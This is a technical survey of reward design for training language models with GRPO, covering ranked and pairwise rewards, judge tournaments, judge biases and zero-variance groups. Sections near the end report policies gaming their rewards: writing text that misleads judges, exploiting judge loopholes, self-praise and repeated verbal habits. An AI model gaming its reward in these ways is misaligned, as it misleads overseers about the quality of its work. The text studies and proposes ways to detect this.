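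Converting the scores to an order helped each time, but only by 0.7 to 1.6 points, and changing the judge helped much more. For images, the conversion accounts for about 12% of the total gain on UniGenBench, which Wang and colleagues built, and about 26% on the older GenEval. The conversion seems to have reduced reward hacking more than one would expect from these figures, since the images they show drifted much less towards the dark style. This fits the outlier explanation better than the variance one, because both versions used the same judge and were standardised.

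Some of the gain from a comparative judge may come from differences in training data or in the model itself. The Ranking Reward Model was trained on rankings of responses by models of different sizes, while Skywork and URM were trained on other data. UnifiedReward-Think is a different model from UnifiedReward. A fairer test would be to train the same model on the same dataset twice, once to score responses and once to compare them.

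Wang and colleagues also simulated a less reliable judge by randomly flipping 10% of the comparisons. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result with pointwise scores. With eight images per prompt, computing rewards took 7 seconds per step with comparisons and 3 with pointwise scores. With sixteen images, it took 22 and 5 seconds. Tournaments can reduce the number of comparisons. These results are indirect evidence for language models, since image generation has its own failure modes.

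Choi, Saha and colleagues (*GOPO*, 2026) tested replacing scores with ranks in language models. They keep an ordinary reward model but use only the order of its scores. The best of $G$ responses gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with eight responses per prompt, and had GPT-5 compare the results with GRPO's after the same number of steps.

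For summaries by the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons, depending on the training step and sampling temperature. For chat, it won 46% to 59%. For the 4-billion-parameter model's final summaries, the result was close to even, with GOPO winning 49% to 54%. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

However, GOPO doesn't just change the spacing. Standardised GRPO advantages have a mean square of 1, while GOPO's is

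$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

or about 1.71 for $G = 8$. A typical advantage is therefore 31% larger, much as if the developer had raised the learning rate. Choi and colleagues report that GOPO moves away from the starting model faster, and link this to its faster learning. Some of its lead at any given step may simply come from taking bigger steps. Rescaling the advantages to a mean square of 1 would test this directly.

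### Ranking answers that a program has already checked

Ranks can also supplement a correctness check. With the check alone, GRPO learns only from groups of answers that include both correct and wrong ones, and Niu and colleagues found that the share of these groups fell below 40% late in training. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), ranks the answers within each group so that every prompt gives a signal.

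Correct answers always rank above wrong ones. Among correct answers, shorter ones rank higher, in steps of 2,048 tokens, and the reward model sets the order within each step. The Ranking Reward Model takes four answers at a time, so a group of eight is split into two sets of four. The drawback is that the best answer in a weak set gets the same initial rank as the best in a strong one.

RLRR comes in two versions. The pure version uses the linear rank reward. The hybrid version adds a small bonus to the correctness reward $c_i$, which is 1 or 0:

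$$R_i = c_i + \tau \tanh\!\left(\frac{k_{\max}}{k_i} - 1\right), \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

Here $k_{\max}$ is the lowest place in the ranking. With eight places, the bonuses from first to last are 0.100, 0.100, 0.093, 0.076, 0.054, 0.032, 0.014 and 0. The formula hardly distinguishes first from second and mostly separates the middle of the ranking from the bottom, although Niu and colleagues describe it as strongly boosting the top answers. No bonus exceeds 0.1, so a wrong answer can't overtake a correct one.

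If all eight answers are correct, standardising these rewards gives the last one an advantage of −1.58. Training would then discourage a correct answer because the others ranked higher. To prevent this, RLRR raises the advantage of a correct answer to −0.001 if it falls below that, and lowers the advantage of a wrong answer to +0.001 if it rises above that. In an all-correct group, training then encourages the top four answers and barely discourages the others. In an all-wrong group, it discourages the lower half and barely encourages the rest. Clipping therefore restores information about whether the answers were correct, which subtracting the group's mean removes.

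| Method | Eight mathematics benchmarks, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Same, 8-billion-parameter model | Two logic benchmarks, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Same, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4 | 62.9 | 12.5 | 54.3 |
| DAPO | 54.0 | 64.2 | 17.6 | 63.3 |
| RLRR, hybrid | 55.4 | 65.9 | 24.8 | 64.8 |
| RLRR, pure | 55.5 | 64.1 | 18.8 | 61.9 |

The figures are average accuracies in percent. DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards groups with no differences in reward, is the harder baseline to beat. The hybrid version beats it in all four columns, but the pure version does so only with the smaller model. The larger model's answers were also shorter with the hybrid version than with GRPO (5,025 tokens against 6,567), as expected when the ranking favours short correct answers.

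Apparently, not much of this gain comes from knowing which correct answer is better. In one ablation, Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above wrong ones but shuffled the order within each kind. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3% for GRPO, 37.5% with the shuffled ranking and 38.0% with the Ranking Reward Model, so about 70% of the gain needed no information about quality beyond correctness. The clipping rule may explain this, since even a random order pushes up correct answers in groups that GRPO would ignore. In a separate ablation on six benchmarks, removing the rule that correct answers rank first lowered the average from 47.1% to 45.7%, while removing the preference for short answers barely changed it, at 47.2%.

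The gain also depends on group size. With eight answers per prompt, RLRR averaged 55.3% and GRPO 54.3%. With sixteen, both averaged 55.4%, because larger groups are less often all correct or all wrong. So the main benefit may be that RLRR with eight answers performs about as well as GRPO with sixteen. This is still useful, since RLRR used only about 9% more computation than GRPO with a correctness check at the same group size.

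### When a ranking has to invent differences

Ranks discard how far apart the responses are. Suppose eight responses are equally good and the judge may not declare ties. Someone has to come first, and the standardised advantage of the top rank is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{3(G-1)}{G+1}} \approx 1.53 \quad \text{for } G = 8.$$

The bottom response gets −1.53. If the order is random, the resulting updates roughly cancel over many steps and only add noise. If the judge breaks near-ties consistently, for example by preferring longer responses, the updates accumulate and the policy learns to write longer ones. Standardised scores have almost the same problem, since they also turn tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Win rates don't prevent illusory advantage, but they do limit the size of any one response's advantage.

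Ranks also don't show when all eight responses are bad, because the least bad one still gets +1.53. Subtracting the mean removes this information from scores too, but a developer who has the raw scores can skip prompts where every score is low.

Ties can be allowed and counted as half a win each, so that eight equal responses have win rates of 0.5 and advantages of zero. But standardisation can then turn a single preference into large advantages. Suppose the judge declares 27 of the 28 pairs tied and prefers one response in the last pair. The win rates in that pair become 0.57 and 0.43, and the others stay at 0.5. After division by the standard deviation, the winner's advantage is +2.0 and the loser's is −2.0, both larger in magnitude than those of the top and bottom responses in a forced ranking. Without the division, they are +0.07 and −0.07.

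De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, allow ties and also skip the division. They trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas, with the model judging its own arguments. It compares all 28 pairs in a group of eight in both orders, and a pair counts as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. To turn the results into rewards, they estimate a strength $s_i$ for each response from the Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry:

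$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}, \qquad \nu > 1.$$

The parameter $\nu$ allows for ties. If two responses are equally strong and $\nu = 1.5$, each wins with probability 0.4 and they tie with probability 0.2. Unlike ranks, the strengths needn't be evenly spaced, so similar responses can get similar rewards.

Judging each pair in both orders doesn't catch every false difference. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge on pairs of arguments that people had rated almost equally. Its verdict changed with the order in 35.1% of these pairs. When it preferred the same argument in both orders, it agreed with the slight human preference only 55.0% of the time, little better than guessing.

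Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, leave out ties. They split each group of responses into random pairs, compare each pair in both orders, and drop both responses if the verdicts conflict. They standardise the rewards of the remaining responses, so a prompt with one decided pair still produces a full-sized update. A prompt on which every pair ties produces no update. Random pairing needs only eight judgments for eight responses, but a good response can lose because it was paired with a better one.

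With numerical scores, a developer can require a minimum margin instead. Suppose a response in the group of four wins only if its score is at least 0.05 higher. The response with 0.90 beats the other three, which tie with each other, so the win rates are 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33. The third response's advantage is negative again, at −0.58 after standardisation. Its sign depends on whether a gap of 0.01 counts as a difference. That should be decided by how accurate the reward model is, not by the ranking method.

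Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, replace the fixed margin with an estimate of that accuracy. They use labelled examples to work out how wrong the judge tends to be, and give each response a range of plausible rewards with centre $m_i$ and half-width $h_i$. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}\,(m_i - m_j),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly uncertainty reduces the weight of a comparison. If the ranges have no width, this is the Dr. GRPO advantage. Equal responses get zero, and small gaps have small effects.

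In an illustration by Lee and colleagues, three responses have ranges centred on 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, and the first range is the widest. Using the centres alone gives the second response an advantage of −0.007. The method gives its loss to the first response a weight of 0.72, because that loss is uncertain, and its win over the third a weight of 0.94. These weights raise its advantage to +0.002. On reasoning benchmarks, Lee and colleagues report average accuracy 5.2% higher in relative terms than the best competing method that used both labelled and unlabelled prompts, and 7.0% higher on tasks unlike those in training. The method needs some examples with known rewards, and it must keep adjusting the ranges as the policy's responses become less like those examples.

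## Running the comparisons and catching judge errors

Comparing every pair of responses in a group of eight, in both orders, takes 56 judge calls per prompt, and a training run may use thousands of prompts. Sports organisers have the same problem when there are too many players for everyone to play each other. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the sports organisers' solutions on agents, which are language models that search the web or call other programs before they answer.

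### Five tournament formats

In ArenaRL, a match compares two responses to the same prompt. The judge scores both, then scores them again in the opposite order, and the response with the higher total wins.

The format that takes the least compute compares every other response with one anchor response. The policy generates the anchor by always choosing the most probable next token, and samples the other seven responses at random as usual. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor once, and the ranking uses their scores from those comparisons, along with the anchor's average score. Two responses that both beat the anchor are never compared with each other, so their order depends on scores from separate comparisons.

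In a Swiss tournament, all eight responses play all three rounds, each time against an opponent with the same record so far. One response finishes with three wins, three finish with two, three with one, and one with none. The total wins of each response's opponents break ties.

Double elimination removes a response after its second defeat. With eight responses, seven have to lose twice, and each match produces one defeat, so the tournament takes 14 matches, or 15 if the winner also loses once. Zhang and colleagues drew the first round at random.

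Single elimination needs only seven matches, but a good response ends up near the bottom if it happens to meet a better one in the first round. ArenaRL reduces this risk by using the ranking from the seven anchor matches to seed the bracket, so the top seed plays the bottom one first and the top two can't meet before the final. It then ranks responses by the round they reached and breaks ties by their scores.

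| Format | Matches for $G = 8$ | Judge calls, both orders | Win rate on Open-Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
| Fixed anchor | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | about 14 | about 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

Zhang and colleagues built Open-Travel, a benchmark of 250 travel requests, such as planning a day in one city. The win rate here is how often two judge models preferred the agent's work to a stored attempt by a stronger model, excluding ties.

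All five formats clearly improved the agent. The differences between them are less certain, because sampling error alone could shift each win rate by about 3 points. Seeded single elimination matched the round robin with half as many matches, and the saving grows with group size. For 64 responses, it needs 126 matches instead of 2,016. Running fewer matches also makes larger groups practical, and larger groups raised the win rate from 20.8% with two responses per prompt to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen.

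Skipping too many comparisons can make the middle of a ranking unreliable. *HumorRank* (2026) ranks language models by how funny their writing is. With a Swiss schedule that used about 22% of the comparisons in a full round robin, the middle ranks became volatile. Agreement between two judges' rankings, measured by Kendall's $\tau$ (a rank correlation with a maximum of 1), fell from 0.889 to 0.667 on one of two benchmarks but rose on the other. Volatile middle ranks matter more in training than on a leaderboard, because GRPO computes an advantage from every rank, not just the top one.

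Brackets also cause delays, since ArenaRL can't draw one until the slowest response is complete. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) instead compares each response, as soon as it is complete, with the current best, median and worst of those already finished. This takes about 18 comparisons for eight responses and about 186 for 64.

### Noisy scores and ArenaRL's main results

Zhang and colleagues argue that clustered scores become a bigger problem as a policy improves, because its responses grow more alike. To measure noise in the scores, they had a judge repeatedly score the responses to one prompt. The scores for a single response varied by an amount "comparable" to the differences between responses. Zhang and colleagues give no ratio, and one prompt is too few to tell how common the problem is.

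Suppose half of the variance in a group's scores is noise, and quality and noise are both normally distributed. One round of scoring then puts two random responses in the right order 75% of the time. Averaging four scores per response would raise this to 85%. That takes 32 calls for eight responses, close to the 28 calls of a seeded bracket. ArenaRL's baselines use ordinary pointwise scoring, so the results don't show whether the simpler fix of averaging scores would have been enough.

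The main experiments compare ArenaRL with GRPO and GSPO, a GRPO variant that limits policy changes over whole responses instead of token by token. All three methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model after supervised training.

| Training | Open-Travel, win rate | Open-DeepResearch, win rate | Open-DeepResearch, valid answers | Writing, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
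| GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

Open-DeepResearch contains 100 research tasks, but its win rate counts only those on which the agent produced a valid answer. GRPO's 25.2% win rate therefore covers only 17 tasks. The baselines usually failed because long searches filled the model's context window before it could answer.

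These gains are large, but the tournaments may not account for all of them. ArenaRL's judge reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer, while the judge for the baselines, GRPO and GSPO, reads only the answer. Reasoning and tool calls determine 60% of the score from ArenaRL's judge for travel, 50% for research and 40% for writing. Unlike the baselines, ArenaRL therefore rewarded good searching directly.

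The evaluation also favours ArenaRL because its judges, like ArenaRL's training judge, compare pairs and score the process. On the three Open-DeepResearch criteria that concern the process, ArenaRL averages 73% and GRPO 30%. On the four that concern the answer itself, ArenaRL averages 58% and GRPO 21%, so scoring the process doesn't explain the whole gap. But letting the judge read tool calls during training could also have improved the answers, for instance by discouraging the endless searches that left the baselines with nothing to submit. Giving a pointwise judge the full record would separate this effect from the effect of ranking.

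One of the two evaluation judges, Qwen3-Max, also supplied the rewards during training. Human verdicts agreed with the model judges' 73.9% of the time, which is some reassurance. On the writing benchmarks, which score finished texts one at a time, ArenaRL's lead over GRPO is smaller, at 6.7 points. All five tournament formats used the same judge, so none of this affects the comparison between them.

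### Scores and tournaments with the same judge

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Tournament-GRPO*. They changed only how verdicts were converted into rewards, and kept the judge, data and number of training steps the same. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with eight responses per prompt. In their basic tournament, a random knockout, each win earns a point. One knockout leaves four of the eight responses tied on zero points, so they redraw the bracket and repeat it.

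| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time, hours | Score at step 600 | Score at step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five versions | 8 | 11.5 | 38.98 | 39.79 |
| Round robin | 28 | 88.6 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

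At step 600, the round robin beat every pointwise version, the best of which scored 42.79. By step 1,100, a pointwise version that standardises each criterion separately had reached 50.71, level with the round robin. The number of knockouts has no consistent effect. Three was the best choice in the table at step 600 but the worst of the tournaments at step 1,100. Each result comes from a single training run, so gaps of several points may be due to chance.

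Yang and colleagues highlight a top score of 55.09, from a format with heats of four responses, but this is the best of ten tournament settings. The ten settings average 51.8 at step 1,100, only about a point above the round robin and the best pointwise version. The same judge model also graded the final reports. These results support tournaments much less strongly than ArenaRL's do, and they make other explanations for ArenaRL's results, such as the judge's access to tool calls, more plausible.

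The number of judge calls is also a poor guide to training time. One knockout needs fewer calls than pointwise scoring, yet training with it took five times as long, probably partly because each call covers two long reports and each round has to wait for the previous one.

### A random opponent from the group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler scheme. It picks one response from the group at random as the reference and compares the others with it. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise, with no further standardisation.

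A response with win rate $w_i$ beats a randomly chosen opponent with probability $w_i$, so its average advantage is

$$w_i \cdot 1 + (1 - w_i)\cdot(-1) = 2\left(w_i - \tfrac12\right).$$

This is twice the advantage a round robin would give without dividing by the standard deviation. The method therefore gives a noisy estimate of a round robin, but needs only 7 comparisons for eight responses instead of 28. The noise comes from the choice of reference. If the third-best response is the reference, the fourth-best gets −1 even though it beats four of the other seven. ArenaRL's anchor format also takes seven matches but keeps the judge's scores, so it can separate a narrow win from a clear one.

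An unusually strong or weak reference would give nearly every response the same advantage, so Jia and colleagues drop a prompt if 13 or more responses in a group of 16 get the same sign.

On their own writing test, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.84, against 2.83 for GRPO with a pointwise reward model, even though the pairwise judge was less accurate. On one set of human preferences about creative writing, the pairwise judge picked the preferred text 57.5% of the time and the pointwise model 64.7%. The pairwise judge may have been harder to exploit, but the experiment changed both the judge and the algorithm, so the cause is unclear. When both methods started from a model that had already had supervised training, people preferred the pairwise version in 28 cases and the pointwise version in 18, and saw no difference in 120.

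### What judge biases do to a ranking

A judge with position bias favours a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first response the higher score in about 60% of comparisons, although the better response came first exactly half the time. After initial fine-tuning, their own judge favoured the second response. Further training on pairs in both orders brought its preference for the first response close to 50%.

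If a program always puts the anchor first, a judge that favours whichever response comes first will favour the anchor in every match, and training will push the policy towards its own most probable text. Randomising the order turns this bias into noise, but in a knockout one unlucky verdict can still eliminate a good response. Judging each pair in both orders cancels the average bias but takes twice as many judge calls.

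Judges can also produce preference cycles, where $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$ and $C$ beats $A$. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens when a judge compares the outputs of three models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles appeared in 4.0% of cases when the models differed clearly in quality and in 8.5% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. Both judges are old, so current rates may be lower.

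The higher rate for similar outputs is a problem for training because all the responses in a group come from the same policy. A group of eight responses contains 56 sets of three, so at a rate of 8.5% it would contain almost five cycles on average.

A round robin treats the three responses in a cycle equally, but in a knockout the draw decides. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ form a cycle and all three beat $D$:

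| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ beats $B$, $C$ beats $D$ | $C$ beats $A$ | $C$ |
| $C$ beats $A$, $B$ beats $D$ | $B$ beats $C$ | $B$ |
| $B$ beats $C$, $A$ beats $D$ | $A$ beats $B$ | $A$ |

Seeding fixes the draw, but it doesn't make the winner any better than the other two.

For the stronger judge, judging each pair in both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. Cycles still occurred when every verdict was the same in both orders, so position bias isn't the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

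A cycle can come from real disagreement among readers rather than a judge's error. Suppose one reader ranks three stories $A, B, C$ from best to worst, another ranks them $B, C, A$, and a third ranks them $C, A, B$. Two of the three prefer $A$ to $B$, two prefer $B$ to $C$, and two prefer $C$ to $A$. As *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains, no reward model that gives each response a single score can represent these majority preferences, because scores always produce a consistent order.

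Length bias is harder to remove, because a judge that prefers longer text will prefer it whichever response comes first. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with pointwise rewards wrote responses 45% longer than the model trained with pairwise rewards, and wrote seven times as much text explaining how well it had met the request.

Xu and colleagues offer a rough comparison of how much length and cycles matter. They ranked 20 models and measured the Spearman correlation with a human ranking. Replacing a fixed opponent with a round robin, which reduces the effect of cycles, raised the correlation from 0.814 to 0.854. Correcting the round robin's verdicts for length raised it to 0.964. The human ranking was itself adjusted for style, which favours the length correction, but the gain is still large enough that a developer should check for length bias before running more matches.

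### Measuring progress against a fixed reference

Win rates in a group always average one half, and so do ArenaRL's rank rewards, so the reward curve stays flat whether the policy improves, stagnates or collapses.

The curve can even mislead if the developer adds another reward. With a round-robin win rate plus a bonus for correct formatting, any rise in the mean total comes from the bonus. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious version with pointwise rewards in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. When they rewarded a model equally for correct answers and for short ones, the total reward rose while correctness collapsed, because short answers were easier to produce. Plotting each reward separately would reveal the problem.

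In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train on round-robin win rates but track progress by comparing the policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o, on held-out prompts. A rise in the win rate against GPT-4o from 30% to 55% would show improvement, at least by the judge's ratings. With 400 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 2.5 points.

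A fixed reference works less well for computing the training reward than for monitoring. Jia and colleagues considered using good responses from earlier in training, but the policy soon surpassed them. Once every response beats the reference, they all get the same reward and the policy has nothing to learn from. For monitoring, a developer can switch to a stronger reference when the win rate nears 100%. Using more than one reference is also worthwhile, because when Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single opponent, only 20% kept the same rank whichever opponent was used.

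The choice of judge matters as much as the choice of reference. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Policies trained with small judges that didn't reason before giving a verdict eventually earned almost perfect rewards, while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

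With small judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the gold-standard scores rose too. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy had learned to write text that misled judges instead of doing the task well. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with a pairwise judge scored 90.8% on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. Neither Arena-Hard's fixed reference nor the different judge used in this test, GPT-4.1, exposed the problem, so someone has to read a sample of the outputs.

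### Signs that a policy is gaming its reward

The clearest sign that a policy is exploiting judge errors is a training reward that rises while an independent measure of quality falls or stalls. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately produces this pattern by training policies with a judge that has a known bias and tracking their scores from a clean copy of the same judge. Policies learned to exploit biases towards certain words and self-praise on both datasets tested, but not a bias towards a certain tone on one dataset or a certain format on the other. The policies that exploited the judge got worse on standard benchmarks, but results from a separate pairwise judge differed, possibly because it favoured the same tricks.

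Where correct answers exist, a developer can count the mistakes that the judge accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) does this on 100 problems every ten training steps, and measures only the increase since the start of training so that the judge's initial errors don't count as gaming. It also shows that a flaw does no harm until the policy finds it. One judge accepted any answer that lacked the usual box around the result. In one run, the policy began to exploit this at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. In another run with the same judge, the policy wrote only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw.

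Open-ended writing has no answer key, but repeated wording can reveal that a model is gaming its reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on counselling and story writing, using reward models built from human preferences. The reward kept rising on both tasks, while scores on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. Meanwhile, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the model's reasoning, although the reward model never scored it.

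These habits aren't faults in any single response, and comparisons within a group can easily miss them. If all eight responses begin with "Okay", the opening can't affect their ranking. A developer has to look across prompts to find these habits, for example by tracking response length, frequent openings and words that suddenly become more common.

Retraining the reward model didn't stop the policy from gaming it. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 training pairs that targeted the habits they had found, but the policy then exploited mostly different ones. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on a test set (78.6% against 78.5%), so test accuracy didn't show that the policy could still exploit it. Training on longer conversations didn't prevent gaming either.

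Penalties that change during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses, labelled to show which had positive advantages, and looks for suspicious habits in the ones that did. A judge then checks every new response for these habits and subtracts 0.5 from its reward for each one it finds. The final benchmark scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for stories, both higher than the best scores reached without penalties. The method adds a judge call for every response, and it can penalise a habit only after the policy has started to show it.

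## Why a reward shared by a whole group or list can stall training

A policy may learn almost nothing even from an accurate reward that it can't game. Song and colleagues had this problem with their task, which is to score how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5, under a stated condition. A score of 4 means the sentences differ only in unimportant details. One input pairs a snowboarder jumping over a hill with a man doing a flip on a snowy mountain, and the condition is the person's connection with the ground. Both people are in the air, so the human score is 4. An untrained model gave this pair 1 because it took the word "on" to mean that the man was touching the mountain.

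An 8-billion-parameter model, given a few worked examples in its prompt but no training, produced scores with a Spearman correlation of 37.9 (multiplied by 100) with the human scores. Song and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, using the ranking quality of a whole batch as the only reward. The correlation rose only to 38.19, even though this reward was very close to the measure they wanted to improve. The same model reached 44.19 with a pointwise reward for being close to the human score, so it was able to learn the task.

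At least four different problems can produce a result like this, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Every response gets the same number

Suppose the policy writes eight essays for one prompt, and the developer rewards the whole set for its variety. The set earns 0.7, so every essay gets a reward of 0.7. The group's mean is then also 0.7, and for a shared reward $R$ in general,

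$$r_1 = \dots = r_G = R \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar r = R \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_i - \bar r = 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The standard deviation is zero too. Training code usually adds a small constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is exactly zero. The set would have no effect on the policy whether its reward was 0.1 or 0.9. Sampling 64 essays instead of eight or raising the learning rate doesn't help.

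A shared reward can still provide a useful training signal if the developer subtracts a baseline fixed in advance. For example, if the baseline were 0.5, the average variety in earlier training, all eight essays would get an advantage of +0.2, and the update would be noisy but right on average. The group mean works as a baseline when each response has its own reward, but when all eight share a reward of 0.7, the mean is also 0.7 and every advantage is zero. Excluding each essay from its own baseline doesn't help, because the mean of the other seven rewards is still 0.7. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that any baseline computed from the group gives zero advantage when all $G$ rewards are equal.

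If only the items inside one response share a reward, GRPO can still compare the responses in a group. For example, when the policy answers a search with a list of ten documents, all ten share that list's NDCG, but the other lists in the group have their own.

A developer can test for this problem by recording the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If it is zero for every prompt at every step, the reward is almost certainly shared. To confirm this, the developer can replace one stored response with gibberish and recompute the rewards. If the reward is shared, all the rewards in the group will still be equal.

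### Different responses earn equal rewards

Rewards can also be equal by coincidence. Take four inputs with true scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5. The policy scores each input twice, which gives two sets of predictions:

| Input | True score | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In each set, two inputs have swapped places, so two ranks are off by one and

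$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8.$$

Suppose each prediction's reward is the correlation of its set. For input A, GRPO compares a prediction of 2 with a prediction of 1. Both earned 0.8, so both get an advantage of zero. The same happens for B, C and D, so the policy learns nothing from either set, even though the first is wrong on A and B and the second is wrong on C and D.

The policy produced at least one correct score for every input. A pointwise reward of 1 minus a quarter of the error would give each correct prediction 1 and each wrong one 0.75, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. The correlation combines the errors into a single number that doesn't show which predictions were wrong.

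Ties like this are common only when the reward can take few values. With four inputs, 3 of the 24 possible orders have a correlation of 0.8. With 24 inputs, there are many more possible correlations, so two sets should rarely tie.

A correctness check has just two values, which makes it much worse. If each response is correct with probability $p$, all $G$ responses get the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

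| Chance that a response is correct | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Zero-variance groups are therefore most common on prompts that are very easy or very hard for the policy. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) counts them in training runs with 256 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. Over the first 200 steps, about 34% of the groups for a model with 0.6 billion parameters had both correct and incorrect responses, and just over 60% were entirely wrong. Larger models had 44% to 49% mixed groups, and more of their zero-variance groups were entirely correct. Recommendation has the same problem when the reward depends on naming one particular item. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), every response missed the target for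 most prompts, so those prompts contributed nothing to the policy gradient.

When rewards are equal by coincidence, only some groups have zero variance, and their share falls as $G$ grows. The developer should then look at the tied responses, or score them with a finer measure such as distance from the human score. If the responses differ in quality, the reward is too coarse. If they are nearly identical, the policy has stopped varying its answers, and a finer reward won't help much. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical responses in some groups during early experiments with PPO and GRPO.

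### Discarding ties or breaking them

Yu and colleagues handle ties with dynamic sampling. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the training program discards every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong. The policy then answers more prompts until the batch is full. In their experiments, a batch held 512 prompts with 16 responses each. Without this filtering, tied groups still count in the batch average, so the update gets smaller and more sensitive to noise. The problem grows during training because, as the policy improves, more prompts get only correct responses.

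A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Several changes raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. But Yu and colleagues added dynamic sampling last, so the 8-point gain may depend on the changes already in place.

Dynamic sampling generates responses that it then discards. If 34% of groups are mixed, filling a batch takes about $1/0.34 \approx 2.9$ times as many responses. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) reports similar ratios. For the same number of updates, dynamic sampling generated 2.94 times as many responses as GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.41 times as many with a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the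 larger one.

Yu and colleagues say that total training time hardly changes. In many systems the update has to wait for the longest response anyway, so generating extra responses alongside it adds little time, and the model needs fewer updates. The extra responses add little time only if the hardware has spare capacity, however. The extra sampling is also easy to miss in published graphs. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that "steps" in results with dynamic sampling usually means updates, and that each update can take five rounds of sampling.

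Sampling the same prompt again until its responses disagree is no way around this. The first response is correct with probability $p$, after which the policy needs $1/(1-p)$ more attempts on average to produce a wrong one. If the first response is wrong, it needs $1/p$ more on average to produce a correct one. Adding the first response to the two weighted cases gives the expected total that *Single-stream Policy Optimization* derives:

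$$1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1.$$

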